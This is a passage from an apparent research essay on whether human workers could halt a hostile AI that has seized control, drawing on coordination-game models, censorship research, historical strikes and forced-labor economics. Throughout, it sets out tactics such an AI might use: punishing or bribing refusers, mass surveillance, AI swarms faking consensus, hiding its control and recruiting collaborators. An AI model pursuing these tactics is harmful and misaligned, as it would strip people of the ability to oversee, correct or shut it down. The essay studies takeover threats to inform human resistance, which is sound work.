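2. The lower her estimate of r, the easier the operation seems to stop. So each worker refuses if her estimate is below some cutoff.
3. Take a worker whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff. She can't tell whether it is high or low compared with other people's, so as far as she knows, the share of workers with lower estimates could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Those are the workers who will refuse.
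4. The chance that this share is at least r is 1 − r.
5. At the cutoff she is indifferent between working and refusing, so 1 − r = c, and therefore r = 1 − c.

When the estimates are very precise, nearly all of them fall on the same side of the cutoff as the true value. So refusal succeeds when r is below 1 − c, and hardly anyone refuses when r is above it. Morris and Shin derive an equivalent condition for speculators deciding whether to attack a currency, and *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025) obtains the same formula for attacks on a policy or regime.

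The private estimates have to be precise relative to public information. If public information leaves r uncertain with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, Guimarães and Morris's condition requires the error in private estimates to have a standard deviation of at most about 10 points. With larger errors, more than one outcome may be possible again.

### How punishment protects an operation

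If the cost c is 0.2, workers can stop any operation that fewer than 80 percent of them could halt by refusing. If an AI raises c to 0.7, that limit falls to 30 percent. The increase protects every operation that needs between 30 and 80 percent of workers to refuse before it halts.

An example is the plant that halts when 40 of its 100 technicians refuse. The technicians stop it at the lower penalty for refusing but all keep working at the higher one, even though each would still be 0.3 better off if they all refused. The AI doesn't have to punish anyone, because nobody refuses. Morris and Shin describe a similar effect when a central bank builds up its reserves. The reserves can prevent an attack on the currency without the bank spending them, because each speculator becomes less confident that the others will attack.

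So far, refusers have lost c even if they won. This is realistic for lost pay, but an AI that had lost control might be unable to punish them. If refusers lose c only when they fail, the worker at the cutoff gains 1 with probability 1 − r and loses c with probability r. The limit then becomes 1/(1 + c).

| Cost of refusing | Limit if refusers always pay it | Limit if they pay only when they fail |
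|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 59% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 53% |

Punishments that would stop if the AI lost power protect it much less than losses that workers would suffer whether or not it lost power. A strike fund that replaced lost pay would help in both cases.

In the model, only workers who refuse gain when work stops, so it leaves out free riding. It also gives workers only one chance to refuse. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, in *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change*, let people try repeatedly and learn as they go. More than one outcome can then be possible, even under assumptions that gave a single prediction when people had one chance. Workers might learn from a failed refusal that the AI is stronger than they thought, or they might learn more during a quiet year before trying again.

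The formula is therefore better for showing the effect of a higher cost than for predicting whether a particular workforce will stop. Economists have begun comparing models like this with real events. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) uses such a model to distinguish factors that make a coup more rewarding from those that make a regime weaker or coordination easier.

### Common knowledge

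Suppose an engineer discovers that an AI has taken over the company and emails the proof separately to each of the 100 technicians. Each technician knows about the takeover but may think that the other 99 don't. If the engineer instead shows the proof at a meeting they all attend, the takeover becomes common knowledge, meaning that each technician also knows that the others know, that the others know this too, and so on.

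People can react much more strongly to news when it is public than when they hear it privately, because they can also infer what others are likely to believe. Morris and Shin use this to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers announce something everyone already knew. For the same reason, an AI might tolerate workers' private suspicions but work hard to prevent a public meeting.

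In February 2026, employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter to try to create common knowledge across the two rival companies. The AI company Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the employees wanted their own companies to refuse too. They accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the other would yield. They wrote that this could work only "if none of us know where the others stand", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

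The organizers verified each signature but let people sign anonymously. More than 160 Google employees and 40 OpenAI employees signed at first, and Fortune (2026) later put the total at nearly 900. That is high for a letter of this kind, but Google's parent company alone employed nearly 200,000 people. A public count can also discourage people if it shows how few others have joined. Common knowledge makes a joint refusal possible but doesn't guarantee it, as in the version of the model where everybody knows r.

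### Hidden opinions

People who fear punishment often pretend to support a ruler they dislike, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he argues that it can make a government look secure until shortly before it falls.

In September 1977, the CIA judged in a study that the shah of Iran's position was very secure. He fled 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted it would succeed. In December 1978, his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April. Lenin made a similar mistake about Russia. Speaking in Switzerland at the start of 1917, he predicted that the revolution would come only after his own generation had died, but it began within weeks.

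In Kuran's model, people weigh the rewards of siding with the government or the opposition against the discomfort of hiding what they really want. The opposition can reward its supporters better as it grows. In one of his examples, nobody opposes the government openly at first. If people expect up to 20 percent of the population to join the opposition, fewer join than expected and the movement dies out. If they expect more than 20 percent, more join than expected, which encourages others to join until everyone has changed sides.

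A rise in discontent may change nothing by itself. In another of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population wants change as strongly as possible, but they all stay silent because everyone else does. A rumor about the opposition's size also won't start a revolution if too few people privately want change or the opposition can offer them too little.

Years of calm at an AI's power stations would therefore not prove that its workers were content. A minor incident might show discontented workers how many of their colleagues felt the same way. But Kuran chose revolutions that happened, so we don't know how many other rulers had equally unhappy subjects and were never overthrown.

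### What censors delete

A ruler who understood Kuran's argument might worry less about criticism than about anything that could bring people together. China's censors seem to have worked this way in 2011. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) built a system that downloaded social media posts from 1,382 websites before the censors could read them, then kept checking which had disappeared. They analyzed 11,382,221 posts.

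The censors removed about 13 percent of posts overall. When discussion of a subject suddenly increased, the share they removed rose by an average of 27 percentage points if the subject was a protest or another event that might lead to collective action. The share fell by 1 point if the subject was a government policy and by 4 points if it was other news.

The censors removed posts that praised the government about as often as posts that criticized it. They removed about 80 percent of each kind during three events linked to collective action, but only about 10 percent of each on three policy and news topics. They left up a post calling a city government shameless and greedy, but deleted one that defended the government's record after a man set off bombs over the demolition of his home.

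The censors deleted most posts about these events, not just calls to assemble. The deleted posts included false rumors that salt protected people from radiation, which had caused a rush to buy it. The censors also always removed pornography and criticism of the censors. King and colleagues couldn't measure how much people censored themselves or what the police did offline, so criticism may have been less safe than these figures suggest.

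An AI could let technicians complain about it freely, as long as they didn't discuss a walkout at another plant. It could even use their complaints to identify grievances and fix them before they spread.

### What AI adds to surveillance

Internet censorship in China required many workers in 2011. King and colleagues report that individual websites employed up to 1,000 censors each, and that 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors also took part. Censors seem to have done most of the work by reading posts themselves, because software wasn't accurate enough.

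AI removes much of this need for labor. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a sharp fall in the cost and staff needed for mass surveillance, and the use of surveillance data to act against people before they have done anything. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government with sufficiently advanced AI might predict and shut down unrest before it had any effect.

In Kuran's account, the shah knew as little about his people's real opinions as they knew about each other's. But an AI that read everyone's messages might know that 45 of the 100 technicians wanted to refuse, while each of them thought they were almost alone.

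Surveillance can also raise the expected loss from refusing. Suppose a worker who refuses loses pay worth 0.2 times the gain from success, and anyone the AI catches also suffers a penalty as large as that gain. If the chance of getting caught is 50 percent, the expected loss rises to 0.7 times the gain, which is enough to protect the plant.

The AI could hardly carry out this threat against 40 technicians it needed, but it could transfer or dismiss three organizers before a walkout and give some other reason. It could also combine the threat with offers that divide the remaining workers.

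People do find ways to organize under surveillance. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026), a paper about Ugandans who oppose an oil pipeline, reviews earlier research on activists. That research found that joining a group makes activists easier to spot but also gives them access to methods of avoiding surveillance, which activists in different countries teach one another. But these activists were avoiding human governments, and their methods might fail against an AI that ran the phone network or the phones themselves.

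### False signals

An AI could also mislead workers about what their colleagues think. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) describes groups of AI agents posing as large numbers of people online. They could fake a consensus, or harass a whistleblower in a way that looked spontaneous. People might also start mistaking real users for bots, so colleagues might ignore a technician who called for a walkout.

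Deceiving workers about whether others will keep working might be more effective than covertly trying to make them like the AI, which the results of Velez and colleagues suggest would be hard. A technician who hates the AI might still work if she believes that everyone else will. People who eat lunch together every day would be harder to deceive than people at distant plants who know each other only online.

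*Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) models a contest in which a government and an opposition leader can both distort what citizens believe about the government's strength. A government on the brink of collapse does best to avoid propaganda, while the opposition keeps sending its own messages. If an AI were in the same position, its silence would not be a sign of confidence. The opposition also does less to sway citizens when attacking the regime would hurt them more. An AI that punished refusal could therefore discourage organizers from trying to persuade workers. But the citizens in this model believe whatever they hear, and workers who knew they faced a hostile AI would be more suspicious.

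AI swarms were not yet a mature technology in late 2026. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes their full capabilities as "emerging rather than entrenched". It adds that the same digital infrastructure has given more people a voice in public life.

### Tools for workers

The letter by Google and OpenAI employees shows how easily people can now organize across companies. Organizers can verify signatures to make the count believable and let people sign anonymously so that they are harder to punish.

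Workers could go further with a conditional pledge. Each technician would secretly promise to refuse if at least 50 of the 100 made the same promise, and nobody would see the names until the count reached 50. Signing early would carry little risk, so the pledge could largely solve the assurance problem. It would help less with free riding, since each technician might still prefer that 50 others signed.

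An AI tool could help workers run such a pledge by checking that signers were real employees, translating between languages or estimating how long the hostile AI could manage without them. But workers would have to be sure that the hostile AI didn't control the tool, because otherwise signing would reveal to it who was willing to stop work. A paper list kept by a trusted colleague might be safer, although it would be hard to use across a thousand plants.

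### Losing to those who continue

Workers who overcame all these problems in one place might still hesitate to stop work if their rivals kept working. Olson pointed out that employers often can't survive if they pay higher wages than competing firms, and that they can readily hire non-union workers to break strikes. Unions therefore had good reason to organize a whole industry rather than a single firm.

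The same difficulty arises between countries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that if growth keeps accelerating, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger even when both sides follow the same growth path. Suppose two countries are level and one stops for three months. If output doubles every year, the other country ends up 19 percent ahead. If output doubles every month, it ends up with eight times as much output.

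A government may keep a suspect AI running for fear of falling behind a rival, as the committee in *AI 2027* does. It would gain little by winning that race if it were certain the AI was hostile, but it may be much less certain than the workers are. It could then punish workers who stopped, even if the AI had no control over the government.

Rivalry between countries also lets an AI rely on one country if workers in another stop. If factories in either of two countries could meet all its needs, workers in both would have to stop to cut it off. For example, if each workforce independently had a 50 percent chance of stopping, the chance that both would stop would be only 25 percent.

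The dispute over military AI put companies in a similar position. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that many people praised Anthropic for taking a stand that risked a major financial loss. But OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*). After the US government banned Anthropic's technology, rival companies pursued or expanded defense deals, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*.

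Employees of these rivals also backed Anthropic in a court filing, which Fortune called an unusual show of solidarity. But signing a letter or a court filing did not commit anyone to stop working. Fortune named one person who had left OpenAI over the dispute, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work.

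## What past refusals to work show

In several historical cases, people whom a ruler or employer badly needed stopped working. In the five below, they knew whom they were opposing and wanted to stop. These cases therefore mainly test the other three conditions for leverage, namely whether people can stop together, are hard to replace in time, and can endure the consequences.

### The Kapp Putsch

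Early on March 13, 1920, a brigade of 5,000 to 6,000 volunteer soldiers marched into Berlin to overthrow Germany's elected government. General Walther von Lüttwitz had sent them because the government was trying to disband the brigade. A nationalist official named Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Nearly all the army commanders in Berlin refused to fire on fellow soldiers. The president and most of the ministers fled, and the Social Democrats among them called on the whole country to strike.

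Most unions backed the call for a general strike the same day. Up to 12 million people stopped work, and Berlin lost its gas, water and electricity. Many senior officials sympathized with the coup, but the ordinary civil servants under them went on strike, leaving Kapp's ministries without staff. He promised new elections and threatened strikers with death, but they did not return to work. The coup collapsed on March 17, four days after it began.

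All five conditions held. The strikers had unions to organize them, and because the government's call was public, each of them knew that everyone else had heard it. Nobody could have replaced 12 million people, and most families could manage without a few days' pay.

Kapp was also an unusually weak opponent. Lüttwitz had brought him into the plot only two days before the march, and several well-known conservatives turned down posts in his government. When Lüttwitz tried to stay in power without Kapp, his commanders deserted him. A better-prepared regime might have lasted longer, and the strike cut off the strikers' own water, which would have become hard to bear within weeks.

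### The Ruhr

In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, because Germany had fallen behind on its First World War reparations. According to German History in Documents and Images, an online archive, the French commander set up a commission to keep coal coming. The German government responded with passive resistance, telling officials, railway workers and miners not to cooperate. It supported those who lost their wages, largely by printing money.

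The occupiers expelled more than 100,000 people and ran the railways themselves. Germany's currency, already in trouble, became worthless. A dollar bought 7,400 marks in December 1922 and 4.2 trillion the following November. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, describes food riots across the Ruhr. In August, strikes elsewhere in Germany helped bring down the government that had begun the resistance. The new chancellor, Gustav Stresemann, ended the resistance on September 26.

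People in the Ruhr knew whom they were resisting, and enough of them cooperated to keep the resistance going for eight months. The last condition clearly failed, because Germany could not bear the cost and gave in first. But the stoppage also hurt France, which gained little. According to 1914-1918-online, France's finances deteriorated and it had to accept international mediation. Its troops left in 1925.

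The historian Arthur Rosenberg doubted there had been much of a stoppage. In *A History of the German Republic* (1936), he calls the passive resistance "a fable" and writes that the mine owners insisted on producing coal because local people and industries needed it, and because the rest of Germany would want a reserve if the two sides reached a compromise. Miners kept digging coal and piling it up at the pits until French troops arrived.

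If Rosenberg is right, the Ruhr is poor evidence of what a complete stoppage can do, but it helps explain why complete stoppages are rare. The Germans needed the coal themselves, and workers who wanted to cut off an AI's electricity would face the same difficulty if the power station also supplied hospitals and homes.

### The Norwegian teachers

In February 1942, Vidkun Quisling, who led Norway's government under German occupation, made every teacher a member of a new fascist organization. Teachers expected to have to indoctrinate their pupils soon. *Tyranny Could Not Quell Them* (Sharp, 1958) draws largely on the memories of a teacher named Haakon Holmboe to describe how they refused.

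A friend handed Holmboe a matchbox containing a short statement of refusal for him to spread secretly in his district. Each teacher was to sign a copy and post it to the government on February 20. One nervous teacher in the mountains first telephoned Holmboe to check that everyone else was going to do it, although someone was probably listening to the call. Between 8,000 and 10,000 of Norway's 12,000 teachers sent the statement.

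The government closed the schools for a month, supposedly for lack of fuel. This was hard to believe in a country full of forests, and people who asked about the closure learned of the protest, which the newspapers had not reported. The police then arrested about 1,000 teachers. At one camp, guards gave 687 of them very little food and made them crawl and run through deep snow. Only 32 gave in. The Germans sent nearly 650 teachers to the Arctic, where one died at work. The teachers who were still free kept refusing, despite rumors that the Germans would shoot the prisoners.

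On April 25 the government announced that the new organization would stop its activities, and it never came into being. By August, most of the prisoners had gone back to teaching without declaring loyalty, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *Allowed to Resume Work* (1942). The article suggested that the German army had wanted them released because it feared an Allied invasion and did not want unrest at the same time. That may explain the releases, but Quisling's government had backed down more than three months earlier.

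All five conditions held, and the teachers had prepared for the last one. Most had been giving 2 percent of their incomes to the resistance, and the families of arrested teachers received the equivalent of their salaries.

But the teachers had refused to join an organization, not to teach. When the government closed the schools, some of them gave lessons in private homes. They won on that demand, but the occupation lasted another three years. Sharp writes that the Germans had no trouble finding laborers, even to build military installations. In the Arctic, the imprisoned teachers unloaded supplies for the German army, sometimes including ammunition. They discussed whether they should, and decided to work slowly.

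If an AI gave an order that offended people, such as one to teach children to worship it, they might likewise defeat that order while still supplying everything the AI needed to stay in power.

### The American air traffic controllers

On August 3, 1981, about 13,000 US federal air traffic controllers went on strike for better pay and a 32-hour week. The law barred them from striking. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then fired the more than 11,000 who had not returned. Their union lost its legal status in October.

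Most flights were soon operating despite the strike, even though the controllers had seemed to be in an excellent position. They were skilled, training a replacement took years, and about 85 percent of the union's members were out on the first day. But the government had made plans. It put supervisors, military controllers and non-strikers to work, and it reduced the number of flights. The union reported 481 near misses in the first year.

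The government took years to rebuild its workforce, but this didn't help the strikers because the government could manage without them while it trained replacements. An AI that lost most of its technicians could likewise switch off less important computers and have the remaining technicians look after the rest.

The controllers also stood together but didn't get enough help from others. Airline pilots could have grounded the planes, but they kept flying. In September at least 250,000 people marched in Washington to support organized labor, which showed sympathy but didn't stop any flights. The strikers alone bore the consequences, and most never got their jobs back.

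### Myanmar

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government on February 1, 2021. Within days, doctors and nurses walked out of public hospitals, followed by teachers, railway workers, bank staff and civil servants. Hundreds of thousands of people joined what became known as the Civil Disobedience Movement. By late May, the army had suspended more than 125,000 of the country's roughly 430,000 schoolteachers, according to the Myanmar Teachers' Federation.

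The stoppage halted trains and closed many bank branches for weeks. The World Bank estimated that the economy shrank by about 18 percent in the year to September 2021, though the pandemic was partly responsible. The army fired strikers, drove railway families out of state housing and arrested organizers. By the end of May, its forces had killed more than 800 people, according to a Burmese monitoring group. Supporters sent the strikers money, but not nearly enough to replace their wages. Some strikers went back to work, while others stayed out for years, fled abroad or joined an armed rebellion. Five years after the coup, the generals were still in power.

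The strikers met the first two conditions and, to a large extent, the third. They could not easily bear the hardship, but their main problem was that the generals did not need them enough. An army can stay in power for a long time without schools or public hospitals. The generals needed soldiers, weapons and money, and much of their foreign currency came from natural gas, which continued to flow. After the energy companies TotalEnergies and Chevron announced in January 2022 that they would leave a large offshore gas field, a Thai company took over running it.

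### Coal miners and oil workers

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that workers' power depends partly on the kind of energy they produce. From the late nineteenth century, industrial countries ran on coal, which large numbers of people dug up and moved through a few railways, canals and docks. Miners worked underground in small groups, far from their managers. A strike at the mines or along the route could halt an economy, and Mitchell thinks workers used this power to win voting rights, legal unions and welfare programs.

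Oil needs fewer workers than coal, and they work above ground, where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines replace most of the people who carried coal. Tankers can change course at sea, so a company that loses oil from one port can often bring it from another. Mitchell argues that the shift from coal to oil weakened workers' ability to make democratic demands.

The obvious objection is that a strike by Iran's oil workers did much to bring down the shah, whose government depended on oil revenue. The strike began in late 1978 and cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than 1 million by the end of the year. A small group of workers can have more leverage than a larger one if it controls a ruler's main source of income. Mitchell's defenders could answer that his argument is mostly about countries that buy oil and can look for another seller, whereas the shah was selling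 it.

Coal miners have also lost strikes. Most British miners struck for a year in 1984 and 1985, but the strike ended without a deal. The government had built up large stocks of coal beforehand, many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working, and power stations burned more oil.

An AI's computing is like Mitchell's oil in that it can move from one data center to another when workers at the first one stop working. Its supply of new chips is more like coal, since it passes through a few factories that are hard to replace. But existing chips last for years, so an AI with a stock of spares could outlast a long strike at those factories, much as the British government outlasted the miners.

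### Hundreds of campaigns

We can't learn how often resistance succeeds from five famous cases. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011), the best-known attempt to find out, compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns, which used methods such as strikes, boycotts and demonstrations, succeeded more than twice as often as the violent ones.

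*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the comparison to 2019. A campaign counts as a success if it achieves its goal within a year of its peak.

| Campaigns | Nonviolent successes | Violent successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Since 2010 | Less than 34% | 8% |

Chenoweth and Stephan think the difference arises mainly because more people are willing to join a nonviolent campaign. Soldiers, officials and business owners are more likely to have friends and relatives in a large and varied movement, and may stop supporting the ruler as a result.

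Chenoweth attributes the later fall in success partly to governments learning how to divide movements, but mostly to changes in the movements. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 percent after 2010. Organizers also came to rely on street demonstrations and social media, which let them gather a crowd quickly but made them easier to watch. They neglected general strikes. The fall in success is therefore weaker evidence against stopping work than it first appears. In February 2020, for example, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike over the coronavirus, and the government closed all but three of its border checkpoints with mainland China.

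Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, suspects that the original comparison missed many nonviolent campaigns that failed early, because they attract less attention than wars or successful revolutions. He cites a count of 13 missing campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth replied that this count may have used different rules for which campaigns to include.

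Dworschak also reran the book's eight main statistical models. In three of them, the advantage of nonviolence was too uncertain to rule out chance, although the book's table marked it as highly significant. In the fullest of the other five, adding one failed nonviolent campaign was usually enough to make the advantage uncertain. But this model adjusts for campaign size, and nonviolence is supposed to work by attracting more people. Without that adjustment, the result was less sensitive to failed campaigns missing from the data, though factors the model leaves out could still explain it.

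Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, concluded that the book had misreported some results in its own favor and that the evidence gives "no clear basis" for a substantial advantage to nonviolence. They added that this doesn't mean nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026.

Workers facing an AI need to know how often strikes succeed, more than whether strikes succeed more often than armed force. Unrecorded failures make that success rate look too high. If another 50 nonviolent campaigns failed unrecorded for every 100 in the data, the rate would be 34 percent instead of 51. Counting refusals that people considered but never attempted would lower it further.

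### What separates success from failure

| Case | Stopped together | Hard to replace in time | Could bear the cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapp Putsch | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a few days | The coup collapsed |
| Ruhr | Partly | Partly | No | Germany gave up, and France gained little |
| Norwegian teachers | Yes | Yes | Yes, with help | The government dropped its plan, but the occupation continued |
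| American controllers | Yes, but without the pilots | No | No | The government fired them |
| Myanmar | Mostly | No, as far as the army was concerned | Many could not | The army stayed in power |

The pattern fits the theory fairly well, but anyone filling in such a table already knows how each case ended. If Kapp had held out for three months, we would probably now say that the German strikers couldn't bear the hardship.

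It is safer to compare past refusals by what each opponent could do without. Kapp could not govern without civil servants, and Quisling could not indoctrinate children without teachers. The generals in Myanmar could do without doctors, and Reagan could do without some of the flights. What an opponent can do without depends on its aims as much as on the workers' skills. An AI that wanted only to keep its servers running would be vulnerable to refusals by far fewer people than one that wanted a prosperous economy.

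How long a refusal has to last also matters. Kapp fell in four days and Quisling's government backed down after about nine weeks, whereas the Germans in the Ruhr held out for more than eight months and still had to give up. Money can help strikers hold out longer, as it did in Norway, but only if it comes from a source the stoppage doesn't ruin. The German government paid people in the Ruhr to resist, but their resistance helped destroy the currency they were paid in.

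Finally, the teachers asked for much less than the strikers in Myanmar did. Quisling could give in and stay in office, but the generals would have had to give up power. A hostile AI would probably also give in more readily on working hours than on whether it stayed in charge.

### How far the cases apply to an AI

None of these cases shows what would happen if an AI hid its control from its workers. People rarely strike against a ruler they don't know they have, so a list of strikes will include almost no successful deceptions. The closest comparison is Crypto AG, whose employees kept working for decades while foreign spies secretly controlled the company.

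Both German stoppages also had government support. The elected ministers called the strike against Kapp, and the government in Berlin organized and paid for the resistance in the Ruhr. If an AI controlled the government, workers would need someone else to call a strike. The Norwegian teachers coordinated through a secret network and illegal newspapers, but an AI that read everyone's messages would be harder to evade than Quisling's police.

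Human rulers also depend on human enforcers, who may not try very hard. The policeman who came for Holmboe waited an hour while he got ready. At another school, the police telephoned to say they had to arrest eight teachers, and the staff met to choose which eight would go. An AI would have the same problem until robots could replace the police. But it might have less to fear from its own side than Lüttwitz did, since copies of one AI may be less likely than generals to desert each other.

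In one way, though, an AI is much more vulnerable than any of these rulers. Kapp lost electricity when Berlin's power workers went on strike, but he could survive without it. An AI in a data center stops running when the electricity fails and the backup generators run out of fuel, which may take only a few days. Workers could stop it by cutting off its power, without having to ruin it financially, as the Germans tried to do to France. But they would have to cut off every data center where it could run, probably in several countries at once, and none of the five groups had to organize a stoppage across borders.

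## How many people an AI would need, and how skilled

If an AI needed only a thousand people, they could organize a strike much more easily than ten million could, but they would also be easier for the AI to bribe, frighten or deceive.

### From tens of millions to a thousand

In the 2026 debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee didn't disagree. She would like someone to map the process from mines to data centers and track how many people could die without affecting the AIs. She thinks it matters greatly whether the AIs need a million people or a thousand. Once they need only thousands or hundreds, an AI might need only a few people it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides.

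Cotra suggested that millions of robots might one day do most of the physical work, with only thousands of people filling the gaps. Lee doubted this because the gaps are spread all over the world. Someone has to climb the telephone poles and crawl under the buildings. If an AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, and robots can do 99 percent of the work there, a person still has to be at the mine to do the rest. Lee didn't know whether the AI would need millions of people or hundreds of millions.

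He also doubted that the number would stay at a thousand for long. An AI that needed only a thousand human bodies could use humanoid robots instead, even if they broke down every week, because it could keep up with repairs on so few.

Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people to sustain the society they had imagined, in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what an AI tells them.

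In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts a confusing period before AI becomes self-sufficient, when people still do a few scattered tasks and nobody is sure how replaceable they are. Workers might have leverage without knowing it, or they might go on strike and discover that they have none.

### Both ends in numbers

Suppose an AI can spend $1 billion a year on its workers beyond their normal wages, and its operations halt if 40 percent of them refuse to work. Each worker has a one-in-a-million chance per year of finding and publishing proof that the AI is in charge. If the AI has to use force, it needs one guard for every ten workers. Gregory's *An Introduction to the Economics of the Gulag* gives roughly that ratio for the Soviet Union's prison camps in the early 1950s, though many of the guards were prisoners themselves.

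| | 10 million workers | 100,000 workers | 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone publishes proof within a year | Over 99.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Guards needed | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| Refusals needed for a halt | 4 million | 40,000 | 400 |
| Extra pay for each worker | $100 | $10,000 | $1 million |

With ten million workers, the AI could hardly keep its secret, and it would need a million guards who might themselves be disloyal. But four million workers would have to refuse in order to stop it, which is more people than most unions have ever had as members. With a thousand workers, only 400 would have to refuse, and they could organize more easily, but the AI could offer each of them a million dollars a year to keep working.

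The thousand workers could ask for far more if they bargained as a group. If their work were worth $100 billion a year to the AI and they got half of that, each would receive $50 million a year. They would have enormous leverage, but they might use it to get rich rather than turn down the money to stop the takeover.

The AI could also choose its workers. If one adult in 10,000 would knowingly serve a hostile AI, out of greed, resentment or a belief that it ought to rule, then about 600,000 of the world's roughly six billion adults would be willing. That is far more than enough if the AI needs a thousand workers, but only 6 percent of the total if it needs ten million.

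If almost anyone can do the work, humanity looks worse off when the AI needs few workers than when it needs many. But if only 100,000 people have the necessary skill, the same rate of one volunteer per 10,000 people gives the AI ten volunteers. A small group of irreplaceable experts would be in a much stronger position, especially if a government that the AI didn't control could find them first, since it could fly a thousand people to safety in a few airliners.

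### Working slowly

Workers who are afraid to strike can still work badly. For example, they can work to rule, which means following every regulation so exactly that the job slows down. This is hard to punish because they are obeying their instructions. A technician might wait for written approval before opening a cabinet, or do a safety check that everyone normally skips.

For routine work, an AI might be able to tolerate this. Suppose it has 100,000 servers, of which 80 fail on an average day, and its technicians can repair up to 100 a day. They can still keep up if they work 20 percent more slowly, but if they slow by 30 percent, they repair only 70 a day and the number of broken servers grows. Servers that are already broken can't fail again, so the number stops growing once 87,500 servers are left running and failures have dropped to 70 a day. The AI would then have lost an eighth of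 its computing power, and most of that loss would take several years.

Even if the technicians stopped repairing servers, about three-quarters of the servers would still be running a year later. The technicians could do more damage by responding slowly in an emergency. When the power fails and a backup generator won't start, the AI may have only minutes to get it fixed, and the repair may depend on someone trying something that isn't in the manual.

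Slow work also hurts the AI more when it needs ideas from its workers. Feynman's group at Los Alamos found better methods after he told them what their calculations were for. People who wanted the project to fail could have kept such ideas to themselves.

### The output of forced labor

Forced laborers have often produced much less than free workers. In *War, Coal, and Forced Labor*, Jopp (2021) estimates that a typical prisoner of war forced to work in Germany's Ruhr coal mines during the First World War was only 32 percent as productive as a regular miner, and violence wasn't a powerful incentive to work.

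At that rate, an AI that replaced 1,000 willing workers with unwilling ones would need more than 3,000 of them, plus over 300 guards at the Gulag's ratio. Coercion therefore makes the workforce larger, and so harder to control. But the 32 percent figure may overstate the effect of unwillingness, since many prisoners had presumably never worked in a mine and may have been in poor health.

Germany used forced labor on a far larger scale in the Second World War. Spoerer (2010), in *Forced Labor in the Third Reich*, writes that concentration camp prisoners saved what strength they had by working as little as possible. Making them all work harder would have taken far more guards. The authorities found that better food and higher pay raised foreign workers' output by more than they cost, but Nazi racial ideology, which an AI would not have, often stood in the way of both.

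Sabotage was rarer than the German security agencies had feared. A former official estimated that foreign workers committed about 6,800 acts of sabotage a year, and the agencies attributed nearly all of them to personal motives. Germany had more than 7.6 million registered foreign workers in August 1944, according to the National WWII Museum's *Nazi Forced Labor Policy in Eastern Europe*, so the estimate amounts to less than one act a year per thousand workers registered then. The real figure must have been higher, because some sabotage went undetected. At one underground factory, prisoners secretly organized to sabotage the V-1 and V-2 missiles they were building, and many of the missiles failed to reach their targets.

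Those 7.6 million people made up a fifth of the labor force, and most had not come willingly. Their poor work made the German war economy less efficient, but the regime fell only when foreign armies defeated it. An AI that faced no such armies might be able to tolerate a lot of inefficiency.

Stalin's government also hoped to get good work out of prisoners without paying for it. According to Gregory, the camps had to add wages and bonuses because force was not enough. When managers cut the rations of prisoners who missed their quotas, the prisoners became too weak to work well. Shortening sentences for good work was one of the most effective incentives, but it meant the best workers left early.

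Much of the work in Soviet labor camps suited coercion. *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953* describes large projects that needed huge numbers of unskilled workers in remote places. Even so, forced labor may not have been worthwhile. In *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism*, Gregory and Harrison (2004) think the Soviet economy performed better after Stalin's successors coerced workers less.

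### What supervision would cost

An AI that relied on people would face what economists call a principal-agent problem. The AI, as the principal, would want its human agents to work hard but couldn't see everything they did.

Suppose slacking for a day saves a worker $20 worth of effort. The AI has a 1 percent chance of catching her, and dismisses her if it does. Otherwise she would keep her job for another 100 days. To deter her from slacking, dismissal must cost her at least $2,000, since 1 percent of $2,000 is $20. So the job has to be worth at least $20 a day more to her than her next-best option, even after subtracting the extra effort of not slacking.

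For ten million workers, that comes to $200 million a day. But if cameras raise the chance of catching a slacker to 50 percent, the job has to be worth only 40 cents a day more, and the total falls to $4 million. AI is good at watching large numbers of people, so it could probably supervise visible work more cheaply than any human employer.

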